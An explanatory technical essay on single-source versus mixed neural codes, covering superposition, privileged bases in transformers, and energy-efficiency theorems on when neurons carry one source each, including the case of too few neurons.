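# One source per neuron or shared neurons when sources outnumber neurons

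## What does it mean for sources to have their own neurons or to share them?

An artificial neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers that later layers use, so the list has to carry the facts about the input that matter for the output, such as how bright a spot is, whether a sentence is in French, or whether a paragraph mentions a dog. Each of these underlying variables is a *source*. Each number in the list is, loosely, the activity of one *neuron*. Each source might have its own neuron, or each neuron might respond to several sources.

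In brains, some neurons track a single variable, such as the animal's own position or the orientation of an edge, while many others respond to mixtures of variables (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024, *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*). Artificial networks also contain both kinds. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond cleanly to curves, but finds that neurons with one clear meaning are rare in large language models. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, and that the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them. This is weak evidence of mixing, since a neuron can have one meaning that GPT-4 failed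 to put into words.

In a *single-source code*, each neuron's activity depends on at most one source. Dorrell and colleagues call such a code modular. A *mixed code* has at least one neuron whose activity depends on more than one source, for whatever reason. Much of the machine-learning literature calls sources "features". Here, d is the number of sources and m is the number of neurons.

What counts as a source is partly a choice. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses the example of coloured shapes. A network could have one neuron for every pairing of colour and shape, so that "red circle" is a source, or one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, so that "red" and "circle" are separate sources that combine. Both are single-source codes, but for different lists of sources, so whether sources outnumber neurons depends on the list.

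### Rotation and overlap

With two neurons, the activity of the layer is a pair of numbers, or a point in a plane. Suppose the sources are the brightness and the size of a spot, with values 3 and 1. In the simplest code the first neuron carries brightness and the second carries size, so the activity is (3, 1). Raising the brightness by one moves the point one step along the first axis, and that step is the *direction* of the source. In general the activity vector h is a weighted sum,

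h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d,

where fᵢ is the value of source i and wᵢ is its direction. Real networks need not add their sources up this neatly. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a substantive claim about networks, with a good deal of evidence behind it, and most of the theory in this area starts from it.

Rotating the whole code by 45 degrees gives brightness the direction (0.71, 0.71) and size the direction (−0.71, 0.71), so the same spot produces the activity (1.41, 2.83). Each neuron now responds to both sources, but no information is lost. The two directions are still perpendicular, and rotating the code back recovers the brightness of 3 and the size of 1 exactly.

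A third source, say the speed of the spot, can't have a direction perpendicular to the other two, because a plane has room for only two mutually perpendicular directions. The most symmetric arrangement sets the three directions 120 degrees apart. Each then has an inner product of −½ with each of the others, where perpendicular directions would have zero. Rotating the code can't remove this overlap, because rotation leaves all inner products unchanged. In general, a space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, so when d exceeds m, any code that gives every source a direction must contain some overlap.

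A neuron that responds to several unrelated sources is *polysemantic*. Both the rotated code and the three-spoke code have polysemantic neurons, but only the three-spoke code has overlapping directions. Someone who inspected the neurons one at a time could easily confuse the two codes. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) draw the same contrast in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* and set rotation aside as a separate cause. Olah calls a rotated code distributed only in a trivial sense. The forum post lists other ways neurons can become polysemantic even when there are plenty of them. Training can stop at a good but untidy solution, one neuron can stand for two sources that usually occur together, and some computations inherently mix their inputs. For example, a small network can multiply x by y using neurons that respond to their sum and difference.

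*Superposition* is a claim about directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) gives the current definition, which has two conditions. The direction of every source in the set must overlap with that of at least one other, and a single *read-out* (or decoder), which maps neural activity back to source values, must recover every source in the set to a chosen accuracy. Two sources can meet both conditions even in a layer with dimensions to spare. The interesting case is the one Elhage and colleagues used to define superposition, in which a layer has more readable sources than dimensions.

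### When the neuron axes matter

Although a rotation loses nothing by itself, whether a source sits on a neuron's axis matters in many layers because something there treats the axes differently from other directions. The most common cause is the ReLU, a function that replaces negative activity with zero, one neuron at a time. Suppose a spot has brightness 1 and size 3. The single-source code gives (1, 3), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The rotated code gives (−1.41, 2.83), which the ReLU turns into (0, 2.83). Rotating back then yields brightness 2 and size 2, an error due entirely to where the source directions lay relative to the axes.

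Firing rates in a brain have the same effect, since a cell cannot fire a negative number of times. A rotated code can still work if each neuron adds a constant large enough to keep its activity above zero, but this uses more energy. The usual measure is *activity energy*, the mean squared activity summed over neurons. Rotation alone doesn't change it, so the spot with values 3 and 1 uses 10 units in either code before any constants are added. The difference comes from the constants, and Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) use it in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* to prove that saving energy favours one source per neuron.

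Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested whether the neuron axes are special in themselves. Bird trained small image autoencoders (networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it) with activation functions that acted along other directions. In one of them, 24 neurons had a tanh function applied along 48 directions that were not the neuron axes. After training, activity clustered around those directions and showed no preference for the neuron axes. Because Bird used small networks and simple images, and removed other sources of axis preference, the experiment shows that the activation function can cause alignment, but not how much it causes in a large model.

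Researchers therefore tend to reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates whose axes are special in some way. By that standard, the *residual stream* of a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, has no neurons. The residual stream is the transformer's main channel, a vector that each layer reads from and adds its results to. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain that its coordinates should be arbitrary because every read and write goes through a weight matrix, so one can rotate the stream, rotate all those matrices to match, and get the same function. The transformer's normalisation step could break this symmetry, but *ARO* (2026) notes that the common variant RMSNorm commutes with rotations, provided that the same rotation is used throughout the network. When Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tried such a rotation on a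 trained model, the loss barely changed. The multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) inside the transformer's layers do have neurons, because they apply an activation function to each coordinate separately.

Trained models do not follow this argument perfectly. In a model with 200 million parameters, the same three researchers found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, with extreme values, which should not happen if the axes were arbitrary. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales the update of each weight separately. Later work supports them. Adam squares each coordinate of the gradient separately, so its updates depend on the choice of axes. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that the updates of plain gradient descent and of the newer algorithm Muon rotate with the weights. The post *adam optimizer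 causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that the special axes vanished from a 12-million-parameter language model when stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam. At a larger scale, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, measured the outliers by excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and grows with extreme values. It was about 1,819 under standard Adam training and 0.04 after they changed the optimizer, the normalisation and the handling of word embeddings. Changing the optimizer alone was not enough, so Adam is probably not the only cause.

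These outliers seem to be a side effect of training, and they do not show that sources line up with coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine separately trained copies of the small language model Pythia-70m and found that their residual streams differed, to a first approximation, by a random rotation. So it makes little sense to ask whether a coordinate of the residual stream belongs to one source. Whether the sources' directions overlap is still a good question, because the answer does not depend on the axes.

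### Reading sources back

Sources with overlapping directions can be misread. In the three-spoke code, suppose brightness is 1 and the other two sources are 0. The obvious way to read a source is to take the inner product of the activity with that source's direction, which gives 1 for brightness but −½ instead of 0 for each of the others. This error, caused by other active sources with overlapping directions, is called *interference*. Applying a ReLU to the read-out removes it here by turning both negative numbers into zeros. But if all three sources are active at equal strength, their directions cancel and the activity is zero, so no read-out can distinguish this case from the one where all three are absent.

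So it matters a great deal how often sources are active together. *Sparsity* describes how rarely a source is active, so a source is sparser when p, the probability that it is active on a given input, is smaller. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the smallest useful example. Two independent sources, each either 0 or 1, share a single dimension in opposite directions, so that the activity is h = f₁ − f₂. An *affine* read-out can only multiply h by a number and add a constant. A *non-linear* read-out can do more. With a ReLU, it can take the positive part of h as the first source and the positive part of −h as the second. This is right except when both sources are active, which happens with probability p².

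Read-outs are usually scored by R², which is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the source. It is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a read-out that always outputs the source's mean. In this example the ReLU read-out scores 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.95 when each source is active with probability p = 1/20. The best affine read-out scores ½ however sparse the sources are. A researcher who tested the layer with an affine probe would therefore miss half the variance of each source, even though a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly.

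Interference can also be helpful, because overlap between sources that tend to occur together can carry useful information. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on the words present in passages of Wikipedia text and found that "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas", because the two words' directions reflected how often they appeared together.

### Three outcomes when neurons run short

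A single-source code with m neurons can carry at most m sources. If the number of sources, d, is larger than m, there is a *shortage*, and there are three possibilities.

The network can dedicate its neurons to some sources and drop the rest. A *dropped source* is not represented in the code, so the read-out can only guess its value. Alternatively, sources can share neurons, but then they interfere with each other. In the two-source example from Shi and colleagues, dedicating the single dimension to one source and always guessing "absent" for the other gives an expected squared error of p. Sharing with the ReLU read-out gives 2p², which is smaller whenever p is below ½. Guessing the dropped source's average value instead lowers the error of dropping to p(1 − p), so sharing is then better only when p is below ⅓. For sources active one time in twenty, the error from sharing is about a tenth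 of the error from dropping with either guess.

The remaining possibility is that some sources have their own neurons and others share. In a small solvable model, Scherlis and colleagues found a similar mix, where the most important sources tended to get a dimension each, less important ones shared dimensions, and the least important were not represented. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy model to compress five sources into two dimensions and found that the balance depended on sparsity. With dense sources, the model kept two and dropped three. At 80% sparsity it kept four in two opposed pairs, and at 90% it kept all five. However, having its own dimension does not guarantee a source its own neuron. The compressed layer in that toy model has no ReLU and allows negative activity, so its axes are arbitrary, and a source with its own dimension may still be spread over several coordinates.

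Large language models seem to be severely short of dimensions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) observe in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that such a model must represent more than fifty thousand tokens (words and pieces of words), as well as more abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions. The two bodies of theory that might predict how a model handles this shortage start from opposite assumptions. The energy argument of Whittington, Dorrell and their colleagues assumes enough neurons for every source and requires an affine read-out to recover every source. The toy models of superposition have too few dimensions, do not penalize activity and allow a ReLU in the read-out. When sources outnumber neurons, does each surviving source keep its own neuron while the others drop out, or do sparse sources share neurons, and which of these describes a large language model?

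## Why does saving energy favour one source per neuron when neurons are plentiful?

The energy argument takes a network with more neurons than sources and asks which code carries every source at the lowest cost. Dorrell and colleagues pose this as an optimisation problem. Let e be the list of source values, each measured from its own average, and let h be the list of neural activities. The codes in the competition all satisfy

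h = Me + b,  h ≥ 0,  e = Wh + c

on every input. The matrix M holds the strength of each neuron's response to each source, with one row per neuron, and b holds one constant per neuron. W and c form the affine read-out, which has to recover the sources exactly. Among these codes, the best is the one with the smallest value of

average of ‖h‖² + λ(‖M‖² + ‖W‖²),

where ‖·‖² is a sum of squared entries and λ is the price of weights relative to activity. The first term is the activity energy. In a single-source code, each row of M has at most one non-zero entry.

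Without a penalty on weights, the problem would have no solution. Halving every activity and doubling the read-out weights recovers the sources just as well with a quarter of the activity energy, and this step could be repeated forever. Two parts of the problem are familiar from machine learning, where the ReLU keeps activity non-negative and weight decay penalizes large weights during training. Penalizing squared activity is less common there.

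### The cost of a mixed neuron

Whittington and colleagues illustrate the argument with a neuron that responds to two sources as 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂. Suppose the sources are independent and each ranges from −a to a. The neuron's response is lowest, at −1.4a, when e₁ = −a and e₂ = a, so it needs an added constant of at least 1.4a to keep its activity from going negative. Its mean squared activity is its variance plus the square of its average. Because the sources average zero, the neuron's average activity equals the constant, which therefore adds at least 1.96a² to the energy.

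Two separate neurons, one carrying 0.8e₁ and the other −0.6e₂, need constants of 0.8a and 0.6a, whose squares add up to 0.64a² + 0.36a² = 1.00a². Their total variance is the same as the mixed neuron's, because the variances of independent sources add. If the sources are uniform over their range, that variance is a²/3, so the mixed neuron uses 2.29a² and the pair uses 1.33a², about 42% less.

The saving does not depend on using extra neurons, because one mixed neuron can't carry two sources by itself. A full mixed code needs a second neuron, such as 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂. Each neuron needs a constant of 1.4a, so the squared constants add up to 3.92a². Two neurons that carry e₁ and e₂ separately need only 2.00a², with the same total variance and read-out weights of the same size.

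For a neuron with weights w₁ and w₂, the squared constant is (|w₁| + |w₂|)²a². This is 2|w₁||w₂|a² more than the total for two separate neurons, and the difference is zero only if one of the weights is zero.

### Two theorems and a correction

Whittington and colleagues proved two theorems from this argument. The first assumes independent sources with mean zero, the same variance σ² and the same range from −a to a. The code has the form h = Me + b and is non-negative, and the variances of its neurons add up to a fixed positive number C. With every constant as small as it can be, the activity energy is

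(1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|,

where the sum runs over every neuron j and every ordered pair of different sources k and l. The first term is the same for all codes. The second is the penalty for mixing, and it vanishes only when each neuron responds to at most one source, so every code with the lowest energy is single-source.

However, the fixed variance is a poor substitute for a task. It prevents the activity from shrinking to zero, but it doesn't force the code to carry every source. A code in which one neuron responds to one source and all the other neurons stay silent also reaches the minimum, so Theorem 1 rules out mixing but not dropped sources.

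Theorem 2 fixes this by adding a read-out. The network now receives observations x = De, in which the sources are mixed. The columns of D must be perpendicular and equally long, which is roughly true when a few sources spread at random over many observed variables. The code must again be non-negative and of the form Me + b. An affine read-out must recover x exactly, and its squared weights must sum to a fixed number K. Under these conditions, every lowest-energy code is single-source and carries all the sources.

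The proof has two steps. First, exact recovery with read-out weights of a given size sets a lower limit on ‖M‖², which a code reaches when its source directions are perpendicular and equally long. Many rotated codes reach this limit, so the second step uses the mixing penalty to distinguish the single-source codes from the rest.

This is the corrected form of Theorem 2. Jacob Zavatone-Veth noticed that the version presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2023 was wrong, and Whittington and colleagues have since added a corrigendum that changes three assumptions. The original required the read-out weights only to be finite, which allowed the halving-and-doubling trick, so no code had the lowest energy. It also required activity to be strictly positive, which excluded the codes that use the least energy, because their neurons' activity falls to zero at its lowest.

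The third change matters most. The original theorem did not assume that activity is a linear function of the sources plus a constant. When neurons outnumber sources, some patterns of activity have no effect on the read-out, and the original proof left them out. These patterns can vary non-linearly with the sources and keep activity non-negative using less energy than constants do.

The corrigendum gives a counterexample with four neurons and two independent sources, each uniform between −1 and 1. Let u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2. The neurons carry the positive parts of u, −u, v and −v. The first neuron minus the second gives u, and the third minus the fourth gives v, so an affine read-out recovers both sources exactly. Every neuron responds to both sources, yet the energy is 2/3, the lowest possible for any non-negative code with a read-out of that size. The best affine code with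 read-out weights of the same size uses 4/3.

Four single-source neurons that carry the positive parts of e₁, −e₁, e₂ and −e₂ also use 2/3, with the same size of read-out, so energy favours neither code here. In this example, single-source codes had an advantage only because of the constants, and a non-linear encoding makes the constants unnecessary for both codes.

Neuroscientists call this kind of encoding ON and OFF channels, in which one neuron carries the upper part of a variable and another the lower part. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) shows when splitting a single variable this way saves energy. For a variable that is never negative, splitting stops saving energy once the probability of a zero exceeds the squared mean divided by the mean square. For example, if a variable is zero with probability q and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, splitting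 it saves energy only while q is below 3/7. Above that, the best code is affine again. The result doesn't cover several such variables encoded together, but it suggests that the counterexample depends on sources that spend little time at zero.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, avoid the linearity assumption in a different setting. Their network learns to classify inputs, and the log-odds between classes are linear functions of the sources. The network has exactly as many neurons as sources, and its linear read-out must reproduce all these log-odds. With no spare neurons, every pattern of activity affects the read-out, so the optimal encoding has to be linear. This closes the gap that the corrigendum found, but only for networks without spare neurons. Among the optimal classifiers with non-negative activity, those that use the least energy have one source per neuron.

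Zhou and Klindt make strong assumptions about the data, though. They assume that the sources are never negative, follow independent exponential distributions within each class, and have the same entropy in every class. In simulations with ten random seeds, networks with a ReLU on the output layer converged slowly to one source per neuron, while networks without it kept mixing sources within neurons. The result held under moderate departures from most of the assumptions, but allowing negative sources substantially weakened the alignment between neurons and sources.

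### When sources depend on each other

Independence is a lot to ask of real sources. Dorrell and colleagues replaced it with an exact condition that applies to any finite dataset. First flip the sign of any source whose lowest value lies further from its average than its highest value does. The optimal code is then single-source if and only if, for every set of weights w that mixes two or more sources,

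(min w·e)² + Σ wⱼwₖ⟨eⱼeₖ⟩ > Σ wⱼ²(min eⱼ)².

The minima run over the dataset, ⟨eⱼeₖ⟩ is the covariance of sources j and k, and the sum on the left covers all ordered pairs of different sources. The left side is the squared constant of the mixed neuron plus the change in variance from adding correlated sources together. The right side contains the squared constants that separate neurons would need. If the inequality fails for even one set of weights, the optimal code is at least partly mixed.

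The coefficient of the weight penalty, λ, does not appear in the condition. For a given strength of response to each source, single-source codes have the smallest possible read-out weights, so the penalty never puts them at a disadvantage.

The condition depends on the corners of the joint range, where several sources are at their extremes at once. The neuron 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ needed a constant of 1.4a only because e₁ = −a and e₂ = a could happen together. Suppose instead that the data consist of four equally common points, each with one source at a or −a and the other at zero. The two sources are uncorrelated, but all four corners are missing. Mixing now uses less energy, because the neuron never falls below −0.8a and its squared constant is therefore 0.64a², while separate neurons still need 1.00a².

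Separate neurons can still be optimal when sources are strongly dependent. Suppose two sources each take only the values a and −a, and agree 99% of the time. Their correlation is 0.98, but the two combinations in which they disagree still occur, so all four corners of their joint range are present and separate neurons remain optimal. Dorrell and colleagues prove that whenever every combination of the sources' extremes can occur, the best code gives each neuron a single source, however the probability is spread over the range.

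The condition also has a geometric form. The lowest values and covariances of the sources define an ellipse, and the optimal code is single-source when the convex hull of the data (the smallest convex shape that contains every data point) encloses this ellipse. To test how sharp this boundary is, Dorrell and colleagues built two datasets that differed by a single point. In the dataset with the extra point, the hull enclosed the ellipse and every neuron in the optimised network responded to one source. Removing that point left part of the ellipse outside the hull, and some neurons then responded to more than one source. Across many other datasets, the condition predicted which codes would contain such mixed neurons, but a standard measure of statistical dependence did not.

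One data point can matter this much only when the read-out has to be perfect. In another experiment, Dorrell and colleagues placed data at the four corners of a square and gave one corner a probability of only 0.01. The network learned a single-source code when reconstruction errors were penalised heavily, but with a lighter penalty it mixed the sources and made some error on the rare corner. It would presumably also mix the two sources that agree 99% of the time if the penalty were light enough.

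Non-linear networks were less sensitive too. Dorrell and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to report which region of an image contained the single lit pixel and where in that region the pixel was. Removing one corner combination from the training data did not produce mixed neurons, but removing several from the same corner did. Removing combinations along the diagonals, which took at most one point from each corner, left the code single-source. The theory therefore predicts the direction of the effect in these networks, but not the exact threshold. It also offers an explanation for why grid cells, which track an animal's position, became mixed with reward in an experiment that kept the possible reward sites fixed but not in one that also scattered rewards at random.

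All of this assumes that the sources reach the network separately or along perpendicular directions. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues extended the exact condition to sources that arrive along overlapping directions, where λ does matter. The weight cost pulls the codes for overlapping sources towards each other, which can mix sources that would otherwise have had their own neurons. It can also separate sources that would otherwise have been mixed. This happens when a missing corner favours mixing two sources with one combination of signs and the weight cost favours the opposite combination, so the two effects cancel.

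### Which ingredients are necessary?

Whittington and colleagues scrambled six independent, uniform sources with a random rotation and trained a linear network with 188 hidden neurons to output linear combinations of the sources. With non-negative activity, a penalty on activity and a penalty on weights, the hidden layer split into separate groups of neurons, one for each source. When they removed any one of these three conditions, neurons still mixed sources, on average over five random seeds.

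The theory explains each failure. If activity can be negative, neurons don't need constants and every rotation of the code uses the same energy. If activity uses no energy, neither do the constants. If weights use no energy, activity can shrink until the energy it uses hardly affects training.

The same three ingredients separated the sources in autoencoders with ten neurons for six sources. In ReLU networks with five hidden layers, they produced single-source codes in every layer when the inputs were linear in the sources, but only in the later layers when Whittington and colleagues cubed the inputs. The theorems apply directly to a layer that feeds a linear read-out, so they should work best in the last hidden layer. Earlier layers have to undo the cubing first, and the theory doesn't cover that computation. The networks were also small, with a handful of known sources, and were trained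 with an explicit penalty on activity that ordinary training usually lacks.

The ReLU does not seem to help simply by making activity sparse, that is, by setting many neurons to zero. Whittington and colleagues penalized the total absolute activity, a standard way to encourage sparsity, and this did not separate the sources at any strength they tried. A sparsity penalty on the weights did not separate them either.

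Squaring activity makes one large constant add more to the penalty than two small ones with the same sum. Penalising absolute activity instead does not favour separate neurons. Suppose two sources are uniform from −a to a. If each has its own neuron and activity can be negative, the average total absolute activity is a, and rotating the code by 45 degrees lowers it to about 0.94a. If activity has to be non-negative, the mixed and separate codes have the same total. The mixed neuron from earlier has an average activity of 1.4a, and the two separate neurons average 0.8a and 0.6a. Dorrell and colleagues prove that penalising any power of activity above one favours separate neurons when all the corners are present, while at a power of exactly one a mixed code can tie.

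Categories are an exception. Exactly one is on at a time, as when an image shows one of six objects. In simulations with six categories, the sparsity penalty and the energy penalties each produced one category per neuron. Whittington and colleagues also prove the energy result, but for a different reason than with independent sources. Two categories can share a neuron without raising its energy, because they are never on together and never push its activity below zero. But their activity patterns then overlap, and telling them apart takes larger read-out weights. Patterns without negative entries are perpendicular only if no neuron is active in both, so the lowest-energy code gives each category its own neurons.

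## What does the energy account predict when there are too few neurons?

Most of the theorems that favour one source per neuron assume that the layer has enough neurons. Theorem 2 of Whittington and colleagues requires at least as many neurons as sources, and the exact condition of Dorrell and colleagues requires at least one more neuron than sources. The simulations also had more neurons than sources. For example, Dorrell and colleagues used six neurons for three sources, twelve for six, and 25 for two in three experiments.

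Only half of the proof of the exact condition uses the extra neuron. If the condition holds, a code with one neuron per source is optimal, and d neurons are enough for it. If the condition fails, adding a neuron that responds weakly to a mix of sources gives a code that uses less energy, but this must be a neuron the original code doesn't already use.

### Why exact read-out becomes impossible

Suppose m neurons carry d independent sources, where m is smaller than d. The affine read-out computes Wh + c, where h is the activity and W has d rows and m columns. Every output is the constant c plus a combination of the m columns of W, so the outputs lie in a flat space of at most m dimensions. The values of d independent sources fill d dimensions, so the read-out must be wrong on some inputs. For example, with two neurons, the outputs lie in a plane and can't match every combination of brightness,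 size and speed, because those combinations fill a volume.

Whittington and colleagues make the same point using matrix rank. If the encoding is affine, exact recovery of the sources requires WM to equal the identity matrix, which has rank d, but with m neurons WM has rank at most m. The geometric version also covers non-linear encodings, so using ON and OFF channels doesn't make exact recovery possible.

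The theorems compare the energy of codes that recover every source exactly, and no such codes exist when there are fewer neurons than sources. A layer with too few neurons therefore doesn't contradict the theorems by mixing sources or confirm them by keeping sources separate.

Dependent sources can be an exception. If speed always equals brightness plus size, two neurons are enough for all three. Five neurons can carry six categories of which exactly one is on, because the sixth category is one minus the sum of the others. The number of neurons needed depends on how many dimensions the sources fill, which is d for independent sources.

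Whether a layer has too few neurons also depends on which sources the rest of the network uses. In discussing "grandmother cells", neurons that respond to one specific person or concept, Whittington and colleagues point out that a network needs at least one neuron for each concept it reads out, with or without mixing, but not one for every possible concept. If an input contains 1,000 sources but later stages read only 80 of them from a layer of 100 neurons, the layer has enough neurons. The energy account predicts that the layer drops the other 920, because carrying them would use energy without helping later stages. Shortages are therefore rarer than a count of every source in the input would suggest, but a layer still has one if later stages need more sources than it has neurons.

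### Removing the read-out

Theorem 1 of Whittington and colleagues still applies when there are fewer neurons than sources, because it fixes only the total variance of the neurons and its proof works for any number of them. In the best codes, each neuron again encodes a single source, so m neurons encode at most m of the d sources and at least d − m are left out.

For example, suppose there are two neurons and three independent sources, each source uniform between −1 and 1, and the neurons' total variance is fixed at 2/3. If one neuron carries brightness and the other carries size, the activity energy is 8/3. If instead one neuron carries the sum of all three sources divided by √3, and the other carries brightness minus size, divided by √2, the energy is 17/3, more than twice as much.

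This is weak support for the prediction that sources drop out, because Theorem 1 includes no reward for encoding more sources. A better test must penalize a code for losing sources.

### Putting a price on errors

None of these papers works out a shortage in which the read-out may make errors, but the smallest case takes only a few lines. Let one neuron carry two independent sources, each uniform between −1 and 1:

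h = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + b, with w₁² + w₂² = 1.

Each source has a variance of 1/3. The best affine read-out estimates source i by multiplying the neuron's deviation from its average by wᵢ, which leaves a mean squared error of (1 − wᵢ²)/3. Because the squared weights add up to one, the two errors add up to 1/3 for every mixture. The energy, however, depends on the mixture and equals 1/3 + (|w₁| + |w₂|)².

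| Encoding weights | Error on e₁ | Error on e₂ | Total error | Activity energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 2.29 |
| 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 2.33 |

The squared read-out weights add up to one in every row as well, so the codes differ only in energy. Even the smallest energy penalty therefore favours giving the neuron to one source and dropping the other. Without one, all the mixtures are equally good.

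The equal mixture has an R² of ½ for each source, as in the example from Shi and colleagues, and the dedicated neuron has an R² of 1 for one source and 0 for the other, so the total is 1 in both cases. In general, when m neurons carry independent sources of equal variance, the R² scores of an affine read-out add up to at most m. Sharing neurons spreads the same total R² over more sources. This limit does not apply to a non-linear read-out.

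The result also holds for larger layers. Suppose a layer with an affine encoding minimises

total squared error + α × (activity energy) + λ × (squared read-out weights),

where α and λ are positive prices, and the sources are independent with the same variance σ² and the same range from −a to a. The activity energy is at least (σ² + a²)‖M‖², and only single-source codes reach this lower limit. If the limit replaces the energy in the formula, the problem treats all rotations of the sources alike. Its best codes carry m perpendicular combinations of the sources, any m will do, and they lose the remaining d − m. Some of these codes give m of the sources a neuron each. Only for these is the true energy as low as the limit, so they are the best codes for the original problem too. The layer keeps m sources in separate neurons and drops the rest.

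This assumes that carrying a source is worth the energy it uses. Whittington and colleagues find that when the read-out has to be exact, each source adds the same amount to the lowest combined energy of activity and weights. If errors are allowed, the layer can save that energy by dropping the source and accepting an error of σ². For sources uniform between −1 and 1, carrying them is worthwhile only when αλ is below 1/12. Above that, the best layer carries no sources, however many neurons it has.

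Whittington and colleagues saw something similar when they trained β-VAEs on dSprites, a set of simple images with five underlying factors, to compare with their own method. β-VAEs are autoencoders with an adjustable penalty that pulls the hidden activity towards a fixed distribution. The β-VAEs that best separated the factors reconstructed the images badly because they had dropped some of their hidden dimensions. They had ten dimensions for five factors, so the penalty caused this, not a shortage of dimensions.

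### When the prediction weakens

If sources have different variances, the total error is smallest when the layer keeps the m sources that vary most, so error largely determines which sources it keeps. The neurons could carry rotated mixtures of those m sources without adding error, but the energy penalty favours giving each source its own neuron.

A dedicated neuron's energy advantage is much smaller when the sources are sparse. Suppose two independent sources are each 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. A neuron dedicated to one of them has an energy of p, while an equal mixture, (f₁ + f₂)/√2, has an energy of p + p². Neither needs a constant, and the total error is again the same for both codes. At p = 1/20 the mixture uses 5% more energy than the dedicated neuron, compared with 75% more for the uniform sources above, so a fairly weak pressure toward mixing could outweigh the difference.

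Correlation is a bigger problem for the prediction. Suppose e₂ copies e₁ on half of the inputs and is independent of it on the rest, which gives a correlation of 0.5. All four corners of the joint range can still occur, so with enough neurons the best code would keep the two sources separate. If there is only one neuron and it encodes only e₁, the total error is 1/4, because e₁ also helps to predict e₂. Encoding an equal mixture of the two sources lowers the error to 1/6 but raises the energy from 4/3 to 5/2.

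The better choice now depends on how heavily energy is penalized, which α sets. With unit-size encoding weights and no penalty on the read-out weights, the dedicated neuron is best when α is above about 0.11, and the equal mixture is best when α is below about 0.05. In between, the best neuron responds to both sources but more strongly to one. A shortage of neurons can therefore make correlated sources share a neuron even with an affine read-out, because a shared neuron can carry what they have in common.

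The calculations so far also assume an affine encoding. This assumption matters less here than it did with plentiful neurons, where the counterexample to the original Theorem 2 relied on patterns of activity that did not affect the read-out. When neurons are scarce, a layer with the smallest possible error has no such patterns. Its read-out uses every neuron, which forces the encoding to be affine.

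A layer could make room for a non-linear encoding by dropping more sources than it has to. Two neurons that each carry one uniform source have a total energy of 8/3. If they instead carry the positive and negative parts of a single source, the energy falls to 1/3 and the error rises by 1/3. This change is worthwhile when the penalty on energy is large. But encoding the positive and negative parts of an equal mixture of two sources would give the same error and energy, so single-source codes would no longer have an advantage.

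### Why the proofs stop at a shortage

Dorrell and colleagues name perfect reconstruction as a limitation of their theory. Their rare-corner experiment allowed errors, but it examined an unlikely combination of values rather than a shortage of neurons.

In an appendix, *Convex Efficient Coding* treats errors more generally by replacing the requirement of exact recovery with a squared-error term. The convex hull of the data must again enclose an ellipse, but the ellipse now depends on the penalties on activity and weights even when the sources arrive along perpendicular directions, and finding it requires numerical optimisation. The appendix still assumes more neurons than sources. Its condition also applies only when every source has a positive encoding strength, so it covers sources that the layer encodes imperfectly but not sources that it drops.

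The same paper lists the need for many neurons as its first limitation. Its proofs describe a code by its similarity matrix Q, whose entries are the inner products of the layer's activity on each pair of inputs. Written in terms of Q, the optimisation problem is *convex*, which means that averaging two allowed matrices gives another allowed matrix, whose objective value is no higher than the average of theirs. In a convex problem, a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall, so the proof only has to show that small changes can't improve the single-source code.

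The number of neurons limits the rank of Q, and averaging matrices can raise the rank above that limit. For example, a single neuron can carry either brightness or size, and each choice gives a matrix of rank one. The average of these two matrices has rank two. It describes a layer in which two neurons carry brightness and size at reduced strength, so a single neuron can't produce it. The problem is therefore no longer convex, and the second step of the proof fails.

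In the one-neuron example, turning the encoding weights gradually from brightness to size raises the energy from 4/3 to 7/3 and then lowers it to 4/3 again, so the two dedicated codes are separate optima with worse codes between them. A neuron can therefore get stuck on brightness even when size varies more and encoding it would reduce the error. A small turn toward size raises the energy in proportion to the turn, but lowers the error only in proportion to the turn's square. When there are too few neurons, which sources they encode may therefore depend on where training starts.

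*Convex Efficient Coding* suggests two ways around the limit on neurons. One is to solve the problem with unlimited neurons and count how many the solution uses. If it uses only a few, it is also the best solution for a layer of that size. The paper uses this method to reduce its requirement from more neurons than data points to more neurons than sources. The method can't go below d neurons if recovery must be exact.

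The other suggestion, which the paper leaves to future work, is to replace the limit on the rank of Q with a limit on the sum of its singular values. This would make the problem convex again but would probably not capture a shortage of neurons. Q has no negative eigenvalues, so the sum of its singular values equals the sum of its diagonal entries, which is the activity energy multiplied by the number of inputs. The new constraint would therefore limit energy, which the problem already penalises, but not the number of neurons.

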